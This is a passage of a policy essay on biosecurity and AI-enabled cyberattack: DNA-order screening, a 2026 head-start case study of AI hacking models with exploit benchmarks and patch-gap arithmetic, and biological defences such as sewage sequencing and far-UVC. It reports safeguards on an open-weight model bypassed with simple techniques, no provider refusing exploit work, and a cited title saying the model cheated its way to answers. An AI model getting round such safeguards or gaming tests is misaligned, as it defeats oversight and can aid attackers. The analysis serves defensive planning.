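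Suppliers that do not screen orders are often a bigger problem than flaws in the screening. Suppose four in five DNA suppliers screen their orders, and screening catches 95% of dangerous ones. If an attacker chooses a supplier at random, the chance of stopping the order is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. Better software that catches 99% would raise this only to about 79%, while persuading the remaining suppliers to screen would raise it to 95%. If the attacker knows which suppliers do not screen, better software at the others would not help. Governments should usually close gaps in coverage before they pay for small improvements in accuracy.

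UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already requires every state to have effective laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. Pan and Cheng want governments to affirm that this duty also covers the risks from AI. Poorer countries may need money for inspectors, as well as screening software, to fulfil it.

New equipment can also let users bypass a supplier's checks. A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on site, does not need to order it. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes this loss of a gatekeeper and quotes Diggans on the remedy of having equipment makers screen their customers as DNA suppliers do. Under American guidance, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, makers should also have sequences checked before a machine produces them. Checking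 sequences is more important than screening customers, because a machine is sold once but may serve many users for years. The sequence check has to be built in from the start, since recalling thousands of machines to add it would be slow and expensive.

Monitoring a bottleneck costs more as more people pass through it. Suppose a check catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, and each flag costs $100 in staff time to investigate.

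| | Narrow bottleneck | Wide bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Attackers among them | 1 | 100 |
| Attackers flagged, on average | 0.9 | 90 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 10 | About 100,000 |
| Cost of investigating | About $1,100 | About $10 million |
| Innocent people flagged per attacker | About 11 | About 1,100 |

The check is equally accurate in both cases, but in the wide case investigators spend nearly all their time on innocent people and may stop taking the flags seriously. Pan and Cheng think AI could help, for example by searching huge numbers of trade records for illicit purchases. AI could make each investigation cheaper, but ten million people would still lose privacy, and a government that had built such a system could use it for other purposes.

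Toner's argument about falling costs also applies to hardware controls. Any rule that names a chip or an amount of memory should therefore have an expiry date, and the agency that runs the rule should have to show that the step it controls still passes the tests before renewing it.

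## Using a head start in software security, from Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Suppliers have few chances to stop someone who runs a hacking model on their own machine, so the targets' main protection is repairs made beforehand. In 2026, some defenders had an unusual chance to make those repairs because they had a powerful hacking model 143 days before the public could download a similar one.

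### From April to August

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find a flaw in a program and write an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to attack, with little human help. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from websites, and succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

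Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave access through Project Glasswing to twelve launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports a budget of $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to groups that maintain open-source software. Members were to find and patch flaws in their own code before this model, or one like it, became widely available.

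Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company had trained it to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights until 28 August so it could test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. A researcher at Concordia AI, which had helped Z.ai write its risk framework, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

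Most people had less of a head start than the 143 days between 7 April and 28 August. Some launch partners had longer, because they had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. About 150 organisations joined on 2 June and had 87 days. A hospital outside the programme had no early access and depended on its suppliers to find flaws, fix them and deliver the fixes.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

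The best comparison comes from ExploitBench, a test built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the tester gives the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can, and scores up to 16 points.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran the test on several models for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published results for GLM-5.3 on 30 October. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports them alongside CAISI's later figure for the same model. Z.ai also published its own scores.

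| Model | CAISI | Japan's institute | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 21% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 33% | |
| GLM-5.3 | About 61%, best of three tries | 52%, one try | 54% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | | 78% |

On this test, GLM-5.3 was roughly level with Mythos Preview but well behind Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Baptista and Chen report a timed test by Z.ai in which GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a lag somewhat longer than 143 days on a wider index of hacking tests, so GLM-5.3 may not match Mythos Preview in every skill.

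The Japanese testers nearly missed the improvement. In their first run GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, worse than the model it replaced, because it never submitted anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. The score rose to 8.34 after they changed three settings that controlled how the model received its own earlier reasoning. A low score for an open-weight model may therefore only show that the tester set it up badly, and an attacker can make the same adjustments. The institute had also reported on 2 October that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent, but it had tested GLM-5.2 even though GLM-5.3 had been public for five weeks.

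GLM-5.3 also has weak safeguards, even before anyone removes them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the security firm Irregular had a similar experience. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

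Some of this skill may come from memory. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, recalling the original code had helped the model. Such recall would not reveal a flaw that was already in the original code. But this limitation matters little for tasks like ExploitBench's, where an attacker already has the patch and wants to know how to use it.

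### What a head start has to achieve

For a head start to work, defenders must put a protection into use before sophisticated adversaries get a substitute for the model, and before its public release. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this. Defenders finish at a rate of μ a year, so that their average wait is 1/μ years. Adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ_S a year, and the release comes after τ years:

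*chance of finishing in time = μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))*

The first part is the chance that, if the model is never released, defenders finish before adversaries. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release date.

The 143-day head start makes τ about 0.39 years, and λ_S is again Commey's illustrative 0.95. Nobody has measured μ, so this example assumes 2 a year, which means an average wait of six months. The two factors in the formula are then each about 0.68, and multiplying them gives about a 46% chance of finishing in time.

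| Defenders' average wait | Chance with a head start of 143 days | Chance with twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 15% | 23% |
| 6 months | 46% | 61% |
| 3 months | 69% | 79% |
| 1 month | 92% | 93% |

Halving the defenders' wait from six months to three helps more than doubling the head start. It also helps slightly more than withholding the model forever, which would raise the chance only to 68% because some adversaries would still steal or build an equivalent. Under these assumptions, it is better to speed up defenders than to lengthen the head start, which gets most of the attention because developers control it.

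The same formula implies that Z.ai's two-week delay raised the chance from about 44% to 46%. The gain is small, but two weeks is enough time for many organisations to install existing fixes.

Commey's formula treats protection as one event, but securing the world's software takes an enormous number of separate repairs. The 46% is more plausible as the average share of repairs that defenders finish in time. A repair made a week late is still useful because it protects people from then on.

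### What defenders did with the time

Within about a month, Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of which they had not yet disclosed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, by the economist Mosk (2026), uses 177,104 publicly recorded flaws to compare 13 Glasswing firms with Chinese technology firms before and after the launch. Anthropic's terms bar the Chinese firms from using its models.

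Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms disclosed more than twice as many flaws as before, and about two and a half times as many high-impact ones. They took no longer to fix a reported flaw. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

Mosk also found that the number of exploited flaws did not change when he compared the Glasswing firms with other large firms outside China, so the last figure does not show a fall in attacks. Suppose a firm discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. If the firm then discloses 2,800 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.5% even though attacks have not fallen. Mosk's results show that publishing many more flaws did not set off more attacks on these firms, which was a real danger. They are weaker evidence that the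 programme prevented attacks, because attackers might never have found some of the extra flaws.

His finding about repair times also relies on data that tends to leave out unfixed flaws, because firms usually disclose a flaw when they have a fix for it. The picture is less favourable in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix by November, more than two months after the head start ended.

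Both findings can be true. Mosk measured firms like Microsoft and Google, which have large security teams. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and a small project may have nobody free to deal with a sudden pile of reports. The ledger may also be missing some fixes.

### Why repair became the limit

A model can search many programs at once, but somebody then has to confirm that each report is real, work out how serious it is, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it. Confirming the reports can itself take a lot of work. Cornelißen points to an experiment with CyberGym, a test of how well AI agents can reproduce known flaws, in which the agents produced 759 crashes that might have indicated new flaws. People checked the crashes by hand and confirmed nine. Reports from newer models are probably better, since Mythos Preview can supply a working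 exploit as proof, but maintainers still have to work out how to repair the program safely.

If a project can repair 50 flaws a month and receives 500 reports, its backlog grows by 450 a month. Doubling the reports produces no extra repairs. It may reduce them, because people spend more time sorting reports, and they may miss the most dangerous flaws.

Glasswing also changed where independent researchers looked for flaws. These researchers earn money by reporting flaws to software makers, and they had no access to Mythos Preview. Mosk found that researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. The shift spread some of the benefit to software that the model had not examined, but it probably also sent more reports to makers with fewer people to handle them.

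Z.ai has also added to the queue. It says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. A project that is already behind on repairs needs tested fixes more than another list of flaws.

### Every fix is also a clue

The *patch gap* is the time between when a software fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. An attacker can infer the flaw by comparing the program before and after the fix. This used to take an expert days or weeks, which gave users time to update. The WannaCry ransomware, for example, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix.

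In June, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much faster AI could turn published security fixes into exploits (*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). They gave Mythos Preview 18 fixes for Firefox, and it produced working exploits for eight. It finished the first in just under an hour, 18 days before the corrected version of Firefox was released. They also gave it 21 fixes for Windows, without the source code, and it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

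Windows updates do not reach everyone quickly. Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations, which is among the faster arrangements, takes about seven days to offer an update to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. Ratings based on what human attackers find worthwhile may therefore need revising.

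The study leaves out much of a real attack. The Firefox tests used one component of the browser without its other protections, and the Windows attacks work only for someone who already has access to the machine. Xiao and colleagues add that attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

By October anyone could try something similar with a public model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI on the complete Firefox browser. They gave it only information an attacker could have had on the day of each release. It broke all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. A user could have lost saved logins and files just by visiting the attacker's web page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and no provider of the model refused the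 work.

The $1,000 does not include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. A criminal would not need to repeat all of their experiments, but could not just type one request and wait. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it, and this should make later attacks harder.

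GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent about another $100,000 trying. They warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. But the same model broke another major browser at a similar cost, so a program's design and release process can still make a large difference.

These results show that when defenders use the head start to fix more flaws, they also publish more clues for attackers. Suppose a software maker publishes 10 fixes a month and each takes 19 days to reach users, the median in Xiao's Firefox tests. Together, those flaws add up to 190 days of exposure a month. If AI helps the maker publish 25 fixes a month, the total rises to 475 days. To get back to 190, the maker would have to deliver each fix in under eight days. Fixing the extra flaws is still worthwhile, because otherwise they would stay open indefinitely, but finding them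 faster without delivering fixes faster can make the next few weeks more dangerous.

### PHP2Shell and the autumn of 2026

On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. Security researchers had reported the flaws after using OpenAI and Google models to examine the code, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

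By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks. Site owners had taken precautions that required emergency work and interrupted some service. It is hard to know how much these precautions mattered, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the owners had waited.

PHP2Shell was one of several serious disclosures that month, which some people called "Black October". By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck credits AI for most of the increase and says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

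Even if attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, the number they exploit rises with the total. At 1.4%, they would exploit 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 when the total was less than half as large. Mosk found no such rise among the Glasswing firms. If both sets of figures are right, most of the additional exploited flaws may be in software whose makers had no early access. But the two studies count exploitation over different periods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

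None of this shows that GLM-5.3 caused the autumn's problems. The PHP researchers used closed models, and much of the rise in recorded flaws comes from defenders searching for them more intensively.

### Would an earlier release have been fine?

A few weeks before PHP2Shell, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that people had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month by then, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He expected more attacks, but thought the risk would accelerate rather than jump suddenly.

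Lambert was answering strong warnings, which he collects in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos because attackers would learn of previously unknown flaws in essentially all software. Anthropic had written more cautiously that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe".

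Some sceptics had already doubted the warnings in June. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. CAISI's figures partly support this. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on a set of hacking puzzles, but lower on ExploitBench, with 41% to Mythos Preview's 57%. GPT-5.5 was also available only through OpenAI's servers, with safeguards, so its launch is weak evidence of what would happen if criminals could download such a model.

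Lambert revisited his claim on 30 October, after the month's disclosures. He largely stood by it but said he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He now expected a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and only the first had happened.

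The calm since GLM-5.3 came out in August is weak evidence about what would have happened if a similar model had been widely available in April. By August, the makers of the most widely used software had been searching their own code with Mythos Preview for nearly five months. In April, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time, and attackers would have needed only one good flaw, while defenders had to find and fix them all. Two months is also a short time for criminals to learn a new tool, and some intrusions take longer than that to discover.

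But Lambert could use the ledger to reply. If only a few per cent of the reported flaws had a fix, most were still open when GLM-5.3 arrived, yet attackers have not used them to cause a catastrophe. Repairs therefore cannot be the whole reason. The most likely other reason, which Lambert and Xiao and colleagues both give, is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Criminals also have to find victims, get in unnoticed and make money, and GLM-5.3 helps less with those steps.

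So an accidental release in April would probably have been considerably worse than the release in August, but the most dramatic predictions look too strong. Comparing attacks on software that Glasswing members had examined with attacks on similar software they had not examined could provide better evidence. If GLM-5.3 has led to more attacks only on the unexamined software, the head start helped a lot.

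### Where the next head start should go

Defenders with access to Mythos 5 have another head start, because that model is still well ahead of GLM-5.3. This head start may be short, since Ament and colleagues expected Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that might be stronger than GLM-5.3, in early November. The delays of 2026 were useful mostly to organisations that could fix vulnerabilities once they were discovered.

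The aim is to close flaws on users' machines, and that depends on every step from discovery to installation. Suppose defenders find 60% of the serious flaws in a program and fix 10% of those before attackers get the model, and half of all users install the fixes. That removes only 3% of the original danger. Finding 90% of the flaws would raise the figure to 4.5%, while fixing 40% of the original finds instead would raise it to 12%. These figures are invented, but the ledger suggests that repair is similarly far behind discovery.

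Anthropic's original budget included 25 times as much in usage credits as in donations to open-source groups. Members could use the credits to write fixes as well as to find flaws, so the ratio exaggerates the imbalance between finding and fixing. But maintainers also need paid time, and anyone who reports a flaw to them could include a tested fix. An AI developer could make including a fix a condition of early access to its model.

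The right kind of help also depends on who receives it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have, separates "keystone defenders" from critical organisations whose security is immature. Glasswing's launch partners are keystone defenders, while a small water company belongs in the other group. Giving the water company a powerful model would achieve little if nobody there could use it. It needs someone to test and repair its systems, or a supplier who delivers fixes automatically.

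Software makers can also shorten the patch gap. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping a security fix private until it is ready to ship, moving it from test versions to the main release sooner, and not leaving several flaws exposed at once if an attacker could combine them. Private fixes are awkward for open-source projects, which normally work in public, and a hurried update can break something customers rely on. Makers could reserve the fastest releases for the most serious flaws.

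Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests a way to choose which flaws to fix first. Besides the usual severity ratings, an organisation would consider whether current open-weight models can exploit a flaw. It would then check whether it runs the affected version, whether outsiders can reach that software, and whether the fix is installed. The institute has not tested whether this leads to better decisions, and it warns against postponing a repair merely because a model failed to exploit the flaw in a test.

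Removing a system from the internet protects it against undiscovered flaws as well as known ones that haven't been fixed. An organisation can start with forgotten servers and rarely used remote-access tools. Software makers can get similar protection by removing whole classes of flaw. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors. This takes longer than a few months, so it should start before the next announcement.

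Some attacks will succeed during the patch gap however well people prepare. The Firefox attack could steal saved logins, so installing the update afterwards would not keep the thief out of the victim's accounts. Organisations need to be able to cancel stolen logins quickly, restore clean copies of their data, and keep essential services running in the meantime. They should also plan to do the first few days of this work themselves, because a firm that has no contract with specialists who respond to break-ins may find that they are busy. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that October's disclosures had already strained these specialists.

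## Building defences against biological attack that do not depend on secrecy

A large software maker can offer a fix to most of its customers' devices within about a week, but protecting people from a new virus takes longer. Scientists can design a vaccine within a day of reading the virus's genome, but they then have to test it, factories have to make it, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. Meanwhile, a contagious virus spreads without further effort from whoever released it. Some malicious software also spreads by itself, but its victims can disconnect a computer and restore it from a clean copy.

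Biological defences are also easier to avoid. A vaccine, drug or test usually works against one pathogen or a family of related ones, so it may be useless if an attacker uses something else. Planners can't prepare a separate defence for every possibility, but they can rely on features that dangerous pathogens share. Any virus or bacterium carries genetic material, which sequencing machines can read even when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Filters can catch airborne pathogens of any species, and ultraviolet light can damage them. These defences do not have to be secret, since an attacker learns little of use from the specifications of an air filter.

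### What delay is for

The best-known plan of this kind is *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt warned that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people might each be able to start a pandemic alone. He was counting trained scientists, so the failure of most beginners in the Boston laboratory trial is only weak evidence against his warning.

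Esvelt uses "delay" to mean keeping dangerous information and materials away from people who might misuse them. He proposes a treaty against research that identifies viruses capable of causing a pandemic, compulsory insurance against catastrophes, and universal screening of DNA orders. But he gives these measures a limited role, because even highly classified information seldom stays secret forever, and one publication could give thousands of people access at once. Delay should last until reliable ways to contain a pandemic virus are available worldwide.

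By then, Esvelt wants a system that can detect any pathogen spreading exponentially, even one that causes no symptoms at first. Essential workers need protective equipment they trust enough to keep working during a very deadly pandemic, and suppliers need stocks of parts that would be hard to replace if world trade stopped. Buildings should block most transmission without anyone having to do anything. He aims to prevent nearly all infections because he doesn't think medicine will be able to treat every possible agent.

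*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar concern, that abilities once limited to state programmes are reaching new groups. It treats resilience as a deterrent in its own right. Resilience could discourage an attacker who wants a particular result and expects to fail, but probably not one who is willing to try anyway.

### Reading everything in the sewage

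Most disease surveillance uses PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. PCR is very sensitive but finds only what the tester chose to look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software identifies what they came from. *Delay, Detect, Defend* proposes raising the alarm when a sequence becomes exponentially more common or appears at several sites. Laboratories can then make a PCR test for the new threat and use it to map the threat's spread.

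A small version of this already works in the United States. A network called CASPER was processing sewage from twenty cities by October 2025, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, runs the network with university laboratories. In March, SecureBio (2026) reported that CASPER had detected a single case of measles in an area with more than a million people. CASPER has now detected measles 21 times in all, but nobody has checked how many cases it missed. At one site near an international airport, it found a mumps vaccine strain that American doctors do not use, probably from someone vaccinated shortly before flying in.

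The fastest result so far took seven days from collecting the sewage to notifying local health officials. SecureBio thinks it could cut this to five days and, with much more money, eventually to three. AI already handles the clear-cut alerts, which has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80%.

Travellers are worth sampling separately because they can carry a new pathogen between continents in a day. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) reports that human viruses make up a much larger share of the genetic material in aircraft sewage than in city sewage, so they should be easier to spot. Results from airport air are less consistent. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O’Connor, 2026) reports that flu in air samples rose and fell with national clinical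 data. The COVID-19 virus turned up in 98.3% of samples, but its measured levels did not significantly match those in sewage or in travellers' noses.

Esvelt estimated in 2022 that the United States could sequence sewage at all 328 of its ports of entry for under $1 billion a year. A basic global network at busy airports might cost only tens of millions. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes spending up to $100 million a year on an American system that would take two to three years to build. Actual budgets are much smaller. SecureBio's detection team, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, reported in 2025 that a charitable grant of $3.03 million paid for three large sequencing runs a week. Britain is putting £3 million into the next phase of a programme that can test one sewage sample for many pathogens (UKHSA, *Sewage detectives*, 2026).

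An alert is also useless if nobody knows what to do with it. The Center for Health Security (2026) says every metagenomic surveillance system now in development or use faces this problem. A health official who learns of an unfamiliar sequence in sewage has no patient to examine and may be reluctant to close an airport over it. Governments could agree in advance which signals trigger more sampling, who tests nearby patients, and when to send out protective equipment.

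Earlier detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially:

*infections when the response starts = infections at the earlier date × 2^(extra days ÷ doubling time)*

If cases double every three days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier lets the response start four doublings sooner, with a sixteenth as many infections (for example, 100 instead of 1,600). Cutting the turnaround from seven days to three would by itself reduce infections at the start of the response by a factor of about 2.5. But if nobody acts on the warning, the 100 infections will still grow to 1,600 in 12 days.

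### Respirators for people who cannot stay at home

Even if most people stay at home for a few weeks, some must still deliver food and keep the power on. Esvelt wants these workers to have a better version of today's powered respirators, which use a battery-driven pump to push filtered air into a mask. He estimates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units, and that a powered respirator in perfect condition would reduce this to between one and six. The improved version would have to be comfortable enough to wear all day, work even when worn badly, and be safe to take off. No such product existed in 2022, though Esvelt thought it needed no scientific breakthrough.

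He estimated that a stockpile for a seventh of the population would cost less than $300 per person. The United States would need about 49 million sets, which would cost up to $15 billion if he meant $300 for each person equipped. That is about twenty times the $750 million that its Strategic National Stockpile receives this year for drugs, vaccines and all other supplies. Ordinary respirators are available now, so a government could start by giving them to hospital staff and power-station operators while engineers work on a better design.

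Stored equipment also deteriorates. Many filters hold an electrical charge that helps them catch particles, but the charge gradually fades, according to *Washable, light-chargeable air filter shows promise for masks and air purifiers*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. CIDRAP describes a washable alternative as promising. Until something like it is on sale, a stockpile needs regular testing and replacement, which add to the purchase cost.

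### Cleaner air and far-ultraviolet light

Ventilation replaces the air in a room, filters remove particles from it, and germicidal ultraviolet light damages microbes so that they can no longer infect anyone. Engineers compare these methods by *equivalent air changes per hour*, the rate of fresh-air ventilation that would reduce live microbes by the same amount. An aircraft cabin gets more than 20 changes an hour, but matching this in an ordinary building is expensive and often noisy.

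Conventional germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers point them away from people. *Far-UVC* light has a shorter wavelength, between about 200 and 230 nanometres, and the outermost layers of the skin and eye absorb it before it reaches the living cells below, so the lamps can shine on an occupied room. Columbia University's *New Type of Ultraviolet Light Makes Indoor Air as Safe as Outdoors* reports that far-UVC lamps in a test chamber produced the equivalent of 184 air changes an hour, compared with a practical maximum of 5 to 20 for other methods. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Far-UVC Light Can Virtually Eliminate Airborne Virus in an Occupied Room* reports that a later test, in a room where people were working, reduced infectious airborne virus by 99.8%, although the researchers had expected about 66%. It also reports that the lamps stayed within current exposure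 limits and did not measurably increase ozone.

These results show that the lamps clean the air, but not how many infections they prevent. People also catch viruses at home and from someone talking directly to them. The closest evidence on infections comes from an Australian trial of germicidal ultraviolet appliances in the communal areas of care homes. CMM's *Study Reports Mixed Results on Germicidal UV Light Effectiveness* reports that the main comparison found no statistically significant fall in respiratory infections, while a second analysis, which followed infections over time, found 12.2% fewer infections a week. InSight+ (2026), an Australian medical magazine, emphasises the favourable result. The lamps probably helped a little, but pandemic plans should not assume that cases will fall by as much as the 99.8% reduction in airborne virus.

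Better evidence on far-UVC may be close. A Danish trial with 635 participants, registered as *Far-UVC and Infections in Long-term Care Facilities*, finished in April 2025, but its registry entry gives no results. PreMiEr's *International Trial to Test Far-UVC Light as a Hospital Disinfection Tool* describes a trial that will compare working lamps with identical dummies in two Bolivian hospitals. But that trial targets drug-resistant bacteria around sinks, so it will not settle how well far-UVC stops a respiratory virus.

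For now, far-UVC is worth installing in places such as clinics, partly to find out what effect it has there. Ventilation and filters are ready for wider use, though they also need maintenance. CIDRAP reports in *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* that purifiers do so only if people use them properly.

### Vaccines and treatments

Governments put most of their preparedness money into medicine. In July 2026, American health agencies asked for $53.3 billion over three years, compared with about $20 billion if funding stays flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*. About 62% of the request is for BARDA, the agency that develops and buys vaccines, treatments and tests.

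In 2022, leading governments aimed to have a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus. Esvelt pointed out that 100 days after scientists sequenced the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, it had infected a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans. A virus released in several airports at once would spread faster. He still supports building vaccine factories around the world, preparing to test vaccines around the first cases, and stockpiling drugs that work against whole families of viruses. But he objects to relying on these measures, because decades of research have not produced a vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV, and a capable attacker could choose an agent that existing medicines don't stop.

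Slowing the spread makes a 100-day vaccine much more useful. In another illustrative outbreak, infections start from a single case and double every three days. After 99 days, 33 doublings would produce about 8.6 billion infections, more than the world's population. (No real outbreak grows so steadily, because people change their behaviour and become immune.) If cleaner air and respirators stretched the doubling time to six days, the same 99 days would produce about 93,000 infections, and most people would still be uninfected when the vaccine arrived. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, a follow-up by Gopal, Bradshaw, Esvelt and colleagues, therefore lists cures alongside protective equipment and healthy buildings.

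### How partial defences add up

An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Several imperfect defences can achieve this together even if none could do it alone. In this illustrative example, each case would infect three others if nobody did anything. Cleaner indoor air cuts transmission by 40%, which leaves 1.8. Respirators and isolation of the sick then halve what remains:

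*3 × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9*

The same defences do better or worse depending on how contagious the pathogen is.

| Others infected by each case, with no defences | After a 40% cut | After halving the rest | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | The outbreak shrinks quickly |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | It shrinks slowly |
| 6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | It keeps growing |

At a reproduction number of 0.9, a hundred new cases lead to 90, then 81, and it takes about 22 rounds of infection to get down to ten. At 0.6, it takes about five. A little extra protection can therefore save months of disruption. The care-home trial is sobering because if cleaner air cut transmission by only 12%, the final number in the middle row would be about 1.3, and the outbreak would grow. Defences can also overlap, so an air filter adds less where everybody already wears a respirator.

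### Years of building, months of warning

Open-weight AI models lag closed ones by months, while a national sequencing system takes years to build and refitting every building would take longer. Governments that wait until a biological capability has spread will be too late. This is a good reason to extend the lag where possible and to start with the quickest defences. Existing sequencing networks can add cities, hospitals can buy respirators this year, and building owners can improve ventilation whenever they renovate. Attackers may also need longer than the AI lag suggests, because they still have to do laboratory work.

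Funding is a more stubborn problem, because it tends to disappear when people stop being afraid. CIDRAP reports criticism of deep American cuts to preparedness during this year's hantavirus and Ebola outbreaks. The Trump administration has requested a new detection programme, Biothreat Radar, while seeking large cuts to the health department. Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, expects Congress to reject the cuts, as it did last year. Even if it does, a laboratory that might lose its budget every autumn will struggle to keep trained staff. More money would not fix everything either, and Prashant Yadav, of the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the agencies' $53.3 billion request does not set out a coherent plan.

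### Untested against an attacker

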